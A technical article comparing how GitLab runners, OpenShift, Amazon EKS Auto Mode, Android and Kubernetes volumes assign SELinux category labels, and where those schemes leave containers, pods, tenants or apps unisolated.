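Each job uses several containers. According to GitLab's *Docker executor*, a helper container downloads the project's source code, restores cached files and fetches the results of earlier jobs. A second container, from an image that the project chooses, then builds the software. Afterwards, a helper container saves the cache and uploads the results. The containers pass files to each other through a shared directory, `/builds`.

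Podman treats each of them as a separate container and gives it its own pair of categories. Andrea Veri, who works on the runners, published a test of what happens next in dragonsreach.it's *SELinux MCS challenges with GitLab Runners* (2026) and, later in May, in Red Hat Developer's *Solutions for SELinux MCS challenges with GitLab runners* (2026). Veri's script imitated the two main steps of a job on Podman 5.8.2:

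1. It started a helper container with a `/builds` volume and the option `:Z`. Podman gave the container the level `s0:c20,c540` and put the same level on the volume.
2. The helper wrote a file, `artifact.txt`, which also got the level `s0:c20,c540`.
3. The script started a build container with the same volume but without `:Z`. Podman gave this container `s0:c46,c331`.
4. The build container tried to list the directory and read the file. Both attempts failed with "Permission denied".

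This is the intended result of the dominance rule, because the second container has neither of the file's two categories. The kernel has no information showing that the two containers belong to one job.

Using `:Z` for both containers would not have solved the problem, because the build container would have relabelled the directory for itself and the helper would have needed a third relabelling before it could upload the results. Red Hat Bugzilla has a similar complaint from 2015, when a new version of Docker began to relabel volumes as private by default. Only the first container to start could use a shared volume, because the kernel denied access to the rest.

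Veri then repeated the test with libkrun, which runs each container in a microVM, a very small virtual machine with its own kernel. The helper got `container_kvm_t:s0:c823,c999` and the build container got `container_kvm_t:s0:c309,c405`, and the kernel again denied access. According to Veri, this happened because `virtiofsd` on the host had the build microVM's label and so could not open the helper's files. SELinux appeared to be absent inside the microVM, which could make such an error hard to diagnose.

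The microVMs failed because each container still had its own, and stronger isolation around the helper and build containers does not help them share files. Veri also reports that Fedora images crashed at startup under libkrun because its built-in kernel lacked a feature they need. However, the published output shows commands running in both microVMs, so the crash cannot have affected every run.

### One fixed label for many jobs

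The simplest way out is to switch SELinux off for the containers. In GitLab's issue tracker, one team described jobs that failed on Docker 18.06 with SELinux support enabled, mostly when they used additional service containers or files from earlier jobs. The jobs succeeded once the team had turned the support off. GitLab's documentation used to recommend disabling SELinux in the container for such problems with Podman, until a contributor objected in GitLab's *SELinux Podman security options* and proposed a fixed label:

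`security_opt = ["label=level:s0:c1000,c1000"]`

Every container the runner starts then has the same level, so the helper and build containers can share files. GitLab's current documentation gives a shorter level, `s0:c1000`, and suggests `label:disable` only for testing.

The fixed label also removes the separation between jobs. Veri points out that if a runner handles four jobs at once, SELinux lets each of them read the others' source code, results and cached libraries. A job normally has no path to another job's directory, so it would first have to escape from its container or find a shared volume, and categories are meant to protect the other jobs when that happens. An escaped job could also change the program that another job is about to publish.

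GNOME gives each kind of build runner a fixed SELinux level, because random labels would have broken every job. General runners have the level `s0:c100,c100`, and runners that build Flatpak packages have `s0:c200,c200`. SELinux therefore isolates the two kinds of job from each other but doesn't isolate jobs of the same kind, and some of GNOME's machines run four jobs of the same kind at once. Veri considers this acceptable because everyone who shares the runners is a GNOME maintainer.

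File permissions do not separate the general jobs either, because GNOME runs Podman under a single Linux account, also called `podman`. GitLab runs jobs as root inside the container by default, and in this kind of Podman setup, root in the container is the `podman` account on the host. If one of four general jobs escapes its container, it therefore has the same user and categories as the other three.

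The general runners also give their containers the `SYS_PTRACE` capability, which some debugging tools need. An escaped job could try to attach a debugger to another job's processes, and the category rule would not prevent it. The Flatpak runners drop all capabilities.

### Why c100,c100 is weaker than it looks

GNOME's general runners have the level `s0:c100,c100`, which is equivalent to `s0:c100` because a set cannot contain the same category twice. Walsh noted in 2018 that SELinux turns `s0:c1,c1` into `s0:c1`. Any container that has c100 and one other category therefore dominates the general runners.

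There are 1,023 such pairs among the 523,776 that Podman can draw:

1,023 / 523,776 = 1/512

Another container started on the same host without a fixed label has a 1 in 512 chance of getting a category pair that includes c100. SELinux would not stop that container from opening the files of every general job. The chance that at least one such container has c100 is about 3.8% with 20 containers and about 18% with 100.

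libvirt had the same weakness until 2021, when its developers stopped it from issuing labels with a single category. The container library also never issues one, but it does not protect an administrator who sets one by hand. `uniqMcs` rejects a new pair only if the identical pair is already in use, and no random pair is identical to `c100,c100`.

GNOME's risk depends on what else runs on its machines. If every container belongs to one of the two kinds of runner, no container gets a random pair of categories and the problem does not arise. The problem is more serious on a general-purpose server where one service has a fixed label and many others do not. GitLab's current example, `s0:c1000`, has the same flaw, although it is at least clearly a single category.

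The fix is to give each kind of runner two different category numbers, such as `s0:c100,c101` for one and `s0:c200,c201` for the other. Only a container with the same pair could then open the files, and the runtime reserves the pair while any container with that pair exists.

### One virtual machine per job

Veri's long-term plan is to run each job in its own virtual machine. The most promising option is Cloud Hypervisor, a program that runs small virtual machines, with a community GitLab plugin called `fleeting-plugin-fleetingd`. The plugin creates a virtual machine for each job and deletes it afterwards. GitLab Runner runs inside the machine, where it downloads the source code, builds the software and uploads the results without separate helper containers, so all of a job's files are on one private disk. Firecracker, the microVM software behind Amazon's Lambda service, would need more work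 because GNOME would have to write its own scripts to prepare, run and clean up each job.

This became more urgent at the end of April 2026, when the kernel bug CVE-2026-31431, known as Copy Fail, became public. The bug lets an ordinary user overwrite four bytes at a time in the kernel's cached copy of any file the user can read. An attacker inside a container can use it to alter a program that runs as root, and so take over the machine. Veri adds that AI models can now find and combine such bugs on their own.

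Categories offer little protection against Copy Fail. The attack needs only permission to read a file, and every container can read the image layers it shares with others. A malicious job could change a program in a shared layer, even though the type `container_ro_file_t` forbids writing, and other containers with that layer would run the altered copy. When each job has its own virtual machine, the attacker would control only that machine's kernel, which the plugin soon deletes.

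### Labels that match the job

Giving each container its own label is too fine-grained when several containers work on the same job. A helper and a build container have to trust each other, because one runs code that the other downloaded. Users of a build service need protection from other people's jobs, but a container runtime that handles each container individually has no information about which ones belong to the same job.

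The same problem occurs over time. GitLab's documentation recommends the fixed label when SELinux stops a job from reusing an existing copy of a project's source code. An earlier job, whose containers had different random pairs, may have left that copy behind. Even a fresh pair for each job would therefore stop later jobs from using the cache. A cache needs a label that lasts as long as the cached files, which in practice means a label for each project or tenant.

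GitLab's setting cannot do this because it applies to a whole runner, not to a job or project. An administrator could set up a separate runner, with its own pair of categories, for each group of projects that trust one another. This would keep the caches usable and the groups isolated from one another, but someone would have to maintain a list of each group's pair.

Podman can group several containers into a pod. According to the manual from Arch Linux, all containers in a pod share one SELinux label, so a volume that one of them mounts with `:Z` is open to the others but closed to containers outside the pod. A pod for each job would have let GNOME's helper and build containers share `/builds` without a fixed label, but GitLab's Docker executor manages containers through Docker's interface, which does not have pods. Kubernetes schedules all its work in pods, and OpenShift gives all pods in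 a namespace the same categories by default.

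## OpenShift and Amazon EKS

Kubernetes runs containers on a cluster of machines called nodes. It groups them into pods, each made up of one or more containers that run together on a node. A user writes a specification for a pod, which a set of central servers called the control plane checks before choosing a node. The user, the control plane or the node could choose the pod's SELinux level. OpenShift centrally sets one level for each project. On Amazon's EKS Auto Mode, the node draws a level for each pod, but the user can override it.

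### The pod author's choice

In plain Kubernetes, the author of a pod can set its level in a field named `seLinuxOptions`:

```
securityContext:
  seLinuxOptions:
    level: "s0:c10,c0"
```

If a pod's author doesn't set the SELinux level, the container runtime on the node allocates a new label, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-1710*, a design document about labelling volumes. The author can also set the SELinux user, role and type. Values set for an individual container override the pod's. All of this requires SELinux to be enabled in the node's operating system.

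AWS's *Protecting the infrastructure (hosts)* recommends that EKS customers use SELinux levels to control which pods share data. Pods with the same level can use the same volume, and pods that need strict isolation can each have a different level. The guide's example level, `s0:c144:c154`, should be `s0:c144,c154`.

The field is convenient for a team with its own cluster, but on a cluster with several tenants, it lets tenants choose the labels that should confine them.

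Suppose tenants A and B have pods on the same node, and the runtime has picked `s0:c309,c383` for B's pod. A can request `s0:c0.c1023`, which dominates every container's level, without knowing B's categories. A still needs a path to B's files, such as a runtime bug or a volume that exposes a host directory, but the categories would no longer protect them.

A pod with `privileged: true` gives A the same access without A having to choose a level, because on most SELinux systems it runs with the exempt type `spc_t`. The runtime CRI-O also ignores the `seLinuxOptions` of such a pod. In an example from Kubernetes, a privileged pod is configured with `s0:c967,c968` but runs at `s0` with no categories. An administrator therefore cannot confine a privileged pod by giving it categories.

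### One level for each namespace

OpenShift chooses a level for each namespace, the administrative unit that normally holds one project's pods. When somebody creates a namespace, OpenShift gives it a range of user IDs, a range of group IDs and an SELinux level. It records them in annotations, which are named values attached to the namespace. In an example from Red Hat's *Workarounds to skip SELinux relabelling in Openshift Data Foundation*, the annotation is:

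`openshift.io/sa.scc.mcs: s0:c25,c20`

All pods in that namespace inherit the level by default.

The allocation range appears to be every pair of categories from c0 to c1023. In Red Hat's *get mcs labels in constant time* (2013), an early version of OpenShift converts the number 523,775 into `s0:c1021,c1023`, the second-to-last pair in numerical order. The current allocator also works through a range in order and, according to its documentation on pkg.go.dev, can reserve a block of several levels for each namespace. Published examples suggest blocks of five. If one counts the pairs from zero in the order `c1,c0`, `c2,c0`, `c2,c1` and so on, `c25,c20` is number 320 and `c28,c7`, from another Red Hat example, is number 385, both multiples of five. With five levels each, 104,755 namespaces would fit into the range.

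A single allocator assigns category pairs for the whole cluster, so two nodes cannot give the same pair to different namespaces, whereas two libvirt hosts can give the same pair to different virtual machines.

Pods in one namespace can share files without special settings. A test procedure in Red Hat's issue tracker starts three copies of a web application in a namespace with the level `s0:c28,c7`, and all three can read and write the same network volume. Upgrades are also easier than with Podman, because a replacement pod has the same categories as the old pod and can open the old pod's data.

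Categories do not separate pods within a namespace. If a public web server and a payroll database share a namespace, a process that escapes from the web server already has the categories on the database's files. Tenants who distrust each other need separate namespaces, and so do parts of one tenant's system that need protection from each other.

### How OpenShift stops a pod from choosing its own level

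OpenShift enforces the namespace's level with security context constraints (SCCs), which are sets of conditions for accepting a pod. OKD's *Managing security context constraints*, the manual for the community edition of OpenShift, describes the check:

1. The control plane collects the SCCs available to the user and to the pod's service account, the identity under which the pod runs. If a Deployment or similar object creates the pod, only the service account counts.
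2. It sorts them by priority and then from most to least restrictive.
3. It fills in settings that the pod's author left out. If the SCC has the SELinux strategy `MustRunAs` and no level of its own, the level comes from the namespace's annotation.
4. It compares every setting with the SCC. If one does not match, it tries the next SCC, and if none matches, it rejects the pod.

By default, every authenticated user may use the `restricted-v2` SCC, which requires pods to use the namespace's SELinux level and forbids privileged pods. If tenant A's namespace has the level `s0:c25,c20` and A requests a pod with `s0:c0.c1023`, the control plane rejects the pod before it reaches a node. A newer SCC, `restricted-v3`, also maps root in the pod to an ordinary user on the host.

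The `anyuid` and `hostaccess` SCCs relax other rules but still require the namespace's SELinux level. `anyuid` lets a pod run as root, and `hostaccess` gives it access to the host's files and processes. The `privileged` SCC accepts any level, so anyone who can use it can get around the categories. Granting it to a service account is particularly risky because every user who can create pods under that account gets the same access.

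The protection also depends on the annotation and on the check itself:

- A namespace with the label `openshift.io/run-level` skips SCCs altogether. OKD reserves the label for OpenShift's own components and warns that other pods there would be highly privileged.
- Anyone who can change a namespace's annotations can give it another tenant's level.
- The annotation can be missing. In January 2026, a user reported to Red Hat that a namespace created with a preset range of user IDs had not received a level.
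- Red Hat's *Resolving overlapping UID ranges in OpenShift namespaces after migration* deals with namespaces that have ended up with the same user IDs. OpenShift stores SELinux levels in the same place, so a migration that copies annotations from another cluster could duplicate levels too.

### Bottlerocket

Amazon EKS is a managed Kubernetes service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). In its Auto Mode, AWS also manages the nodes, which run a variant of Bottlerocket, AWS's Linux system for containers.

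Bottlerocket does not let anyone switch SELinux off. On many other systems, a root process with enough privileges can do so while the machine is running. AWS's *Security features of Bottlerocket, an open source Linux-based operating system* describes an attacker who escapes from a privileged container and tries to disable SELinux or stop its enforcement. Both commands fail with "Invalid argument" because AWS builds the kernel without these options. Newer versions of Bottlerocket also limit root's ability to modify the running kernel, which would be another way to disable SELinux.

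Bottlerocket has its own SELinux policy with three main types for containers:

| Type | Used for | What SELinux allows |
|---|---|---|
| `container_t` | Ordinary containers | No access to the socket that controls Bottlerocket's settings |
| `control_t` | Privileged containers and AWS's control container | Access to the settings, but no changes to stored image layers |
| `super_t` | The administrator's troubleshooting container | Everything, though the kernel logs violations |

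A privileged container is therefore more restricted than one with `spc_t` on other systems. In an AWS test, the kernel blocked a privileged container running as root from deleting another container's image layer. However, an attacker with `control_t` can change the system's settings, and on standard Bottlerocket they can use this to start a host container with the powers of `super_t`. Auto Mode disables host containers, so this route should not work there.

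The restrictions on `control_t` do not prevent it from accessing other tenants' private files. Ben Cressey, a Bottlerocket developer, gives its label as `control_t:s0-s0:c0.c1023`. The high level includes every category, so it dominates the levels of all the pods on the node.

A pod's settings can also specify `super_t`. In *privileged*, bcressey (2024) reported that a pod with both `privileged: true` and `type: super_t` ran as `control_t`, because the runtime containerd discards the SELinux settings of privileged containers. The workaround was to leave out `privileged: true`, list the required capabilities individually and keep `type: super_t`. The pod then ran as `super_t`, which is more powerful than `control_t`, but had no access to the host's devices. A rule that only rejects `privileged: true` would allow this pod.

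Bottlerocket began enforcing categories in version 1.3.0, in 2021, when it added the category rules to its policy. Processes in the same AWS article have levels such as `s0:c458,c557`, but AWS lists category enforcement as future work. An administrator who sees categories in a process list therefore still has to check that the policy enforces them.

### Labels on Auto Mode nodes

On Auto Mode nodes, most non-privileged pods each automatically get their own pair of categories. According to AWS's *Troubleshoot EKS Auto Mode*, even a pod that runs as root and can see the host's file system cannot tamper with the host's files, use the container runtime or obtain the node agent's secret keys.

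The Kubernetes access mode `ReadWriteOnce` normally lets several pods on one node use a volume. On Auto Mode, they cannot use it at the same time because they have different categories, according to the same page. AWS recommends giving pods that share a volume the same level with three categories, such as `s0:c123,c456,c789`. AWS says this will not conflict with automatic labels, which have only two.

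That is true of identical labels, and no pod with two categories can read files that have three. But a pod with three categories can read files that have two if its own categories include both. A process with `c123,c456,c789` dominates the pairs `c123,c456`, `c123,c789` and `c456,c789`. Each automatically labelled pod has a 3 in 523,776 chance, or about 1 in 175,000, of drawing one of these pairs. An accidental match is therefore very unlikely, but a user can choose a level with many more categories, as in the example of tenant A, and so dominate many more pairs.

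Auto Mode's GPU nodes probably label pods in the same way. According to AWS's *EKS Auto Mode data plane*, they run a version of the same operating system with drivers for NVIDIA's GPUs or Amazon's own accelerators, and the description of the pod labels makes no exception for them. In AWS's *Deploy an accelerated workload*, a sample pod uses a GPU without `privileged: true` or any SELinux settings, so it should get its own pair like any other pod. A later Bottlerocket release changed the SELinux policy to let containers communicate with NVIDIA's MPS daemon, which lets several processes share a GPU. This change would have been unnecessary if GPU nodes did not enforce the policy.

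This evidence is indirect, and AWS promises the labels only for "most" unprivileged pods. A customer can check a running GPU pod's label by reading `/proc/self/attr/current` inside the pod.

### Admission policies on EKS

The standard Kubernetes policies do not replace OpenShift's check on levels. The Pod Security Standards define three profiles (privileged, baseline and restricted), and an administrator can apply one to each namespace. The baseline profile rejects privileged pods and limits the SELinux types that a pod may request, but it does not limit the level. *Prevent SELinux containers from running with unnecessary privileges*, a check from the policy tool vendor Datree, has a similar gap. It accepts only `container_t`, `container_init_t` and `container_kvm_t`, which rules out `super_t` and `spc_t`, but a pod that requests `container_t` with the level `s0:c0.c1023` would pass.

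OpenShift runs both SCCs and the Kubernetes check. According to VSHN's *Pod Security*, OpenShift 4.11 introduced the Kubernetes check, which for the restricted profile only logged violations and warned users. SCCs still rejected pods with the wrong SELinux level.

Without extra policies, the same requests lead to different results on the three systems:

| Request in the pod specification | Kubernetes with CRI-O | OpenShift with `restricted-v2` | EKS Auto Mode |
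|---|---|---|---|
| No SELinux settings | Random pair | The namespace's pair | Random pair |
| Another tenant's level | That level | Rejected | That level |
| `s0:c0.c1023` | Every category | Rejected | Every category |
| `privileged: true` | `spc_t` | Rejected | `control_t` |
| A powerful type without `privileged: true` | `spc_t` | Rejected | `super_t` |

AWS recommends blocking privileged pods and the two powerful types with Gatekeeper or Kyverno, tools that check pods against an administrator's rules. On a shared cluster, the administrator also needs a rule for the level that covers every container's settings as well as the pod's, because a container's setting takes precedence. Otherwise, a user could set an acceptable level on the pod and `s0:c0.c1023` on a container inside it.

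Such rules also have to cover debugging tools. AWS does not allow SSH access to Auto Mode nodes, but its troubleshooting guide shows how to start a debugging pod with administrator rights and enter the host's file tree from there. A tenant who can create this kind of pod can reach the host's files without breaking out of a container.

### Sharing, isolation and the control plane

OpenShift's labels suit a tenant whose pods need the same files, such as a training job and the service that later loads the model. The level stays the same when pods restart or move to another node. EKS Auto Mode better protects a tenant's pods from each other, because a process that escapes from one pod lacks the categories for the others. When pods have to share files, their author must choose a level for them, and the pods with that level lose this protection from each other.

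The designs also differ when several nodes use the same storage. OpenShift's allocator gives namespaces different category pairs across the whole cluster, but nodes that draw pairs at random can choose the same pair, as libvirt hosts can.

OpenShift depends more on its control plane than EKS Auto Mode does, because the control plane has to allocate the levels, protect the annotations and run the SCC check on each pod. A mistake in any of these can put two tenants at the same level on every node. On Auto Mode, the node assigns a pair of categories even if the control plane has no SELinux rules, so a careless administrator still gets some separation. But this protects tenants only from accidents and from attackers who take over an existing pod. A tenant who can write pod specifications can request every category, and only a check in the control plane will stop that.

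An administrator can use OpenShift's approach on EKS by adding a Kyverno rule that writes the tenant's level into each new pod, overwriting any level the user has set. Levels of three categories would work well, since neither a different set of three nor an automatically assigned pair can dominate them. The administrator then has to maintain the list of tenants and their levels by hand, which OpenShift does automatically.

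## Android and the spread of category labels

Android, which runs on the Linux kernel, is a much larger user of mandatory access control than containers and virtual machines are. Google's *The Android Show* (2025) put the number of active Android devices at more than 3 billion. SELinux enforces its policy on these devices, and since Android 9, in 2018, most newly written apps have had their own categories. Android computes the categories from the existing ID numbers of the app and the phone's user.

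### From one shared label to one per app

Android gives every app its own Linux user ID (UID) and runs it in its own process. At first, only ordinary file permissions based on these UIDs separated apps from each other, and an app could remove that protection by making its files readable to everyone.

Android adopted SELinux in stages. According to the Android Open Source Project's documentation, Android 4.3 only logged violations, Android 4.4 enforced the policy for a few important system services, and Android 5.0 enforced it for everything. The project's *Application Sandbox* explains that all third-party apps still had the same label in Android 5.0. SELinux therefore protected the system from apps but did not protect apps from each other. Type enforcement leaves the same gap between containers.

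Android 6.0 used categories to separate the people who share a device, such as a parent and child with one tablet. Smalley's *Enable per-user isolation for normal apps* says that an app running for one person cannot read or write files that another person's apps created, even if the permission bits let everyone do so. Android 9 added categories for individual apps. Changing a file's permission bits does not change its categories, so an app can no longer expose its private files to other apps by mistake.

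### Computing the categories

An Android UID encodes a user number and an app number. Dividing the UID by 100,000 gives the user number, and the remainder minus 10,000 gives the app number. UID 10123 therefore belongs to app 123 of user 0, the first user.

The labelling code from the Android Open Source Project divides the 1,024 categories into four blocks of 256 and takes one category from each. It writes the app number *a* and the user number *u* as two digits each in base 256:

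*a* = 256*a*₁ + *a*₀ and *u* = 256*u*₁ + *u*₀, with every digit between 0 and 255.

The categories are then

*a*₀, 256 + *a*₁, 512 + *u*₀ and 768 + *u*₁.

For app 123 of user 0, *a*₀ is 123 and the other three digits are 0. This gives 123, 256 + 0, 512 + 0 and 768 + 0, so the app's process has the label

`u:r:untrusted_app:s0:c123,c256,c512,c768`

and its private files have the same four categories. Other apps and users change one or more of them:

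| App number | User number | UID | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | 0 | 10123 | `c123,c256,c512,c768` |
| 124 | 0 | 10124 | `c124,c256,c512,c768` |
| 379 | 0 | 10379 | `c123,c257,c512,c768` |
| 123 | 10 | 1010123 | `c123,c256,c522,c768` |
| 15 | 1 | 110015 | `c15,c256,c513,c768` |

The last row is the example label in Android Open Source Project's *SELinux concepts*, decoded.

If two identities differ in app or user, at least one of their four digits differs. In that digit's block, each label has one category that the other lacks, so neither label dominates the other.

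The separate blocks are needed to stop one app's label from matching or dominating another's. If the code used the two digits of the app number directly as categories, app 258 (digits 1 and 2) and app 513 (digits 2 and 1) would both get `c1,c2`, because a set has no order. App 257 (digits 1 and 1) would get only `c1`, so both of the others would dominate it. Libvirt had this dominance flaw until 2021. With the blocks, the three apps get `c2,c257`, `c1,c258` and `c1,c257`, plus the user's two categories.

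Android therefore doesn't need a list of labels in use. It has to keep UIDs unique, but it already did that for file permissions. Two apps that share a UID also share a label. An app keeps its UID through updates and restarts, so it never loses access to its old files the way an upgraded Podman container can.

The scheme allows 65,536 app numbers and 65,536 user numbers, which combine into about 4.3 billion labels, compared with 523,776 for random pairs. The code rejects larger app or user numbers because they would wrap around and repeat earlier labels.

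Different kinds of process can still have the same categories. Android can run an app's third-party components, such as advertising code, in a separate process called an SDK sandbox, which has its own UID. To compute the sandbox's categories, Android subtracts a different starting number from the UID than it does for apps, so the sandbox of app 123 gets the same categories as app 123. The two have different types, and type enforcement has to isolate them from each other.

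A server cluster could compute labels from tenant numbers in the same way. Every node would compute the same label for a tenant without a shared register, which would avoid the duplicates that separate libvirt hosts can produce. But a label with four categories dominates six of the possible category pairs. If the cluster also ran containers with random pairs, each container would have a 1 in 87,296 chance of getting a pair that a given tenant's label dominates.

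### Which apps get their own categories

An app's label depends on its target version, the Android version that its developer declares it was written for. The app configuration file from the Android Open Source Project lists the rules:

| Kind of app | Source of its categories |
|---|---|
| Third-party app targeting Android 9 or later | App and user numbers |
| Third-party app targeting an earlier version | User number |
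| App that runs without installation | App and user numbers |
| App signed with the system's own key, such as the system interface | User number |
| Privileged preinstalled app, such as Google Play services | User number, with some exceptions |

*SELinux concepts* dates the isolation of apps by category to Android 12, but *Application Sandbox* and the change that introduced this isolation tie it to apps targeting Android 9.

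An old app on a new phone therefore has only its user's two categories. For user 0 these are `c512,c768`, which are a subset of the four that a newer app has. The results for two third-party apps with the same user are:

| App requesting access | Owner of the file | Category check |
|---|---|---|
| Newer | Newer | Denied |
| Newer | Older | Allowed |
| Older | Newer | Denied |
| Older | Older | Allowed |

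The behavior in the second row is deliberate. Android previously required an app and a file to have the same categories. OmniROM's *Enforce per-app data protections for targetSdk 28+*, a copy of the change, explains that Android switched to dominance for compatibility with older apps. File permissions still apply, so a newer app normally cannot read an older app's data. But if the older app opens its files and directories to everyone, SELinux does not stop the user's other apps from reading them.

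The same weakness affects some preinstalled software. Apps signed with the system's key have only user categories, and their private files share the type `app_data_file` with those of third-party apps. Under these rules, UIDs are their main protection against the same user's third-party apps. Privileged apps' files have a separate type, which the policy can also use to protect them.

### How Android's rules differ from those for containers

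The Android policy from the Android Open Source Project uses dominance to control which apps can open private files, but several of its other rules differ from the Reference Policy's:

| Operation | Containers | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a private file | Process must dominate the file | Same |
| Reading a file that another process opened and passed on | Process must dominate the file | No category check for app data |
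| Changing a file's label | Process must dominate the old and new labels | Levels must be equal |
| Sending a signal to a process | Sender must dominate the receiver | Levels must be equal |
| Processes without the category restriction | All except those with a constrained type | Only those with a trusted type |

The rule for passing on open files solves a problem that GNOME had with its build containers. An Android app can open one of its own files and hand the open file to another app, which can then read it without having the categories needed to open it. The first app can therefore share one file without relabelling it or giving access to the whole directory.

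Unlike a container process, an Android app cannot remove the categories from its own files, because when it relabels a file, the new level must equal the app's own.

Older apps with two categories can run on the same phone as newer apps with four. Multilevel security traditionally lets a process write to an object whose level dominates its own, so an older app could have written to a newer app's objects. Smalley required equal levels for all write operations in *sepolicy* partly to prevent this. The later switch to dominance relaxed the requirement for private app files, but an older app still lacks the categories to open a newer app's files.

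System services with a trusted type skip the category check, as the container runtime does on a server. But a separate rule from the Android Open Source Project forbids most of them from opening apps' private files. The few exceptions include `installd`, which sets up apps' directories. Other trusted services can read or write such a file only after another process has opened it for them. An attacker who takes over one of these services therefore gains less than one who takes over a server's container runtime.

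The categories do not restrict Binder, the system that Android apps use to call each other. The policy contains a rule for it, but the rule is disabled because apps need to communicate. The labels protect an app's files from other apps, but an app can still send its data to another app, even if both are malicious.

Phone makers have little freedom to weaken any of this. The Android Open Source Project's compatibility definition for Android 17 requires SELinux to enforce the policy for every process type. It also requires separate sandboxes for third-party apps targeting Android 9 or later, and forbids settings that would let users or app developers configure SELinux. On EKS, by contrast, a pod's author can choose its SELinux level.

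### Shipped, enforcing and in use

On servers, an operating system may include SELinux without enforcing its policy, or enforce the policy without using categories to separate any programs.

Red Hat Enterprise Linux shows the second difference. SELinux enforces its policy by default, and type enforcement confines many ordinary services, such as the SSH server, as well as containers. The policy also includes categories, but Red Hat's *Configuring Multi-Category Security for data confidentiality*, in the version 10 manual, still lists only the few uses given for earlier versions, mainly virtual machines and containers.

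Earlier versions of SUSE's enterprise server used AppArmor by default, but version 16 uses SELinux. SUSE's *Understanding SELinux Basics* (2026) gives enforcing mode as the default. For SAP's business software, though, SUSE provides a package that sets SELinux to permissive mode, in which the kernel logs violations without blocking them. Files on such a server have labels, but SELinux does not protect them.

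A sample status report in SUSE's guide shows a system that enforces SELinux without giving each program its own small set of categories to separate it from the others. The first system process runs at `s0`, while the SSH server and the administrator's session both have the range `s0-s0:c0.c1023`.

Container software may also leave the labels off, as Docker does by default. According to a security rule published by ATO Pathways, Mirantis Kubernetes Engine, a commercial Kubernetes product, also applies no SELinux options to containers by default. The rule says administrators should start it with SELinux enabled.

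DISA's *Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026), which sets requirements for US military systems, tells auditors to run `getenforce` and check that SELinux will also enforce its policy after a restart. A server whose containers all lack categories would pass both checks. To find out whether SELinux separates the containers, an auditor has to look at the labels of the running processes.

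The defaults on the main systems are:

| System | SELinux installed | Enforcing | What gets its own categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android 9 and later | Yes | Yes | Device users and most newer third-party apps |
| Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux | Yes | Yes | Virtual machines, sandboxes, and containers if their software supports it |
| OpenShift | Yes | Yes | Namespaces |
| SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 16 | Yes | Yes, except with the SAP package | Virtual machines and containers if their software assigns categories |
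| Bottlerocket on EKS Auto Mode | Yes | Yes | Most unprivileged pods |
| Ubuntu and Debian | AppArmor is the default | No | Nothing |

These are defaults, and administrators can change most of them. They are also not a count of the servers using each system, so they provide no figure to compare with Android's. Google's figure does not separate devices by Android version, and devices older than Android 9 may have categories only for users, or none at all.

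SELinux confines ordinary server programs and billions of phones as well as virtual machines and containers, so the common claim is wrong about mandatory labels in general. It is closer to the truth about categories on servers, which mainly isolate virtual machines and containers.

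## Kubernetes volumes and shared file systems

Categories can keep containers apart only if the kernel also has the right labels for their files. The runtime labels a container's own file tree when it creates the container. But datasets and model checkpoints are usually on volumes that outlast the container, and a whole cluster often shares the underlying storage. The kernel can take a file's label from the file's stored metadata or from an option that a node sets when it mounts the volume. Kubernetes relied on stored labels for years, and in August 2026 it made the mount option its default for volumes that support it.

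### Labels stored with each file

SELinux keeps a file's label in the file system's extended attributes, according to Debian's SELinux manual page. The attribute, `security.selinux`, is separate from the file's contents, so a program can change the label without rewriting the data.

When a pod starts, the container runtime traditionally rewrites the SELinux label on every file that the pod's containers can see, as Podman does with `:Z`. For most storage, the kubelet (Kubernetes' agent on each node) decides whether a volume needs this by checking its mount options. If they include `seclabel`, the file system can store labels, and the kubelet asks the runtime to relabel the volume.

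Relabeling time depends on the number of files, not their size. If each file took a millisecond on remote storage, relabeling a 700 GB checkpoint stored in 100 files would take a tenth of a second, while a dataset of 10 million small images would take nearly three hours. The pod cannot start until the runtime has finished. If the pod relies on random categories, the runtime has to relabel the volume every time the pod is recreated.

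Relabelling can also fail on a nearly full volume, because a label may need a little space. The runtime cannot change labels on a read-only volume.

Stored labels also make it hard for pods to share data. Suppose pod A has the categories `c1,c2`, and somebody starts pod B with `c8,c9` on the same volume. The runtime relabels every file for B, and A loses access to its data. According to the design document for Kubernetes proposal 1710, this happens even if the pods are on different nodes, because both nodes read the labels from the same storage. A training job could lose access to its checkpoint directory this way when a colleague starts a pod to evaluate the model.

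The runtime is exempt from the category rule. When Kubernetes mounts a volume for a pod, the runtime relabels the files for that pod without checking whose categories they had before. Stored labels can therefore stop a process that has escaped from another container, but they cannot stop a pod for which Kubernetes mounts the volume.

A Kubernetes flaw, CVE-2021-25741, made automatic relabelling more dangerous. A user could make Kubernetes mount the host's file system as a volume in a pod. The runtime would then relabel the host's files, removing the protection SELinux would otherwise have given them.

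### One label for the whole mount

With a context mount, the node gives the kernel a single label for everything on the volume:

`context="system_u:object_r:container_file_t:s0:c10,c0"`

The quotation marks are necessary because commas normally separate mount options. The kernel treats every file on the mount as having this label and ignores any labels on the storage. Mounting takes the same time however many files the volume holds, and it works on read-only and nearly full volumes. Mounting with a label also limits the damage from a flaw like CVE-2021-25741. An attacker could still get the host's files into a pod, but the files would keep their own labels and the kernel would deny the pod access.

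Nobody can relabel individual files on a context mount, and the usual command, `chcon`, fails with "Operation not supported". A process in a container therefore cannot strip the categories from its files. However, the kernel does not store labels for new files on the mount. If somebody later mounts the volume without the `context` option, those files appear with a default label, and containers may be unable to use them until the runtime relabels them.

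On a single node, most file systems accept only one context label at a time. The first mount sets the label, and mounting the same volume again with a different one fails. Containers normally get their volumes through bind mounts, which inherit the label and make an existing directory available at another path. The network file systems CephFS and GlusterFS, however, allow separate mounts with different labels on one node, as does NFS with the `nosharecache` option. NFS mounts with this option do not share cached data, so a node may have to fetch and cache the same model file twice.

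The `mount` program also mounts the volume without the label, and without an error message, if the file `/etc/selinux/config` or SELinux's kernel interface at `/sys/fs/selinux` is missing. Storage drivers for Kubernetes often run in containers, which have neither unless the driver's vendor makes them available from the host. The kubelet therefore checks the finished mount. If a driver declares support for context mounts but has not applied the label, the pod does not start.

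### Proposal 1710 and Kubernetes 1.37

Kubernetes introduced context mounts in stages because they can break existing applications. A partial version appeared in version 1.25. Since version 1.28, Kubernetes has used them by default for volumes with the access mode `ReadWriteOncePod`. Only one pod at a time can use such a volume, so two pods cannot need different labels for it simultaneously.

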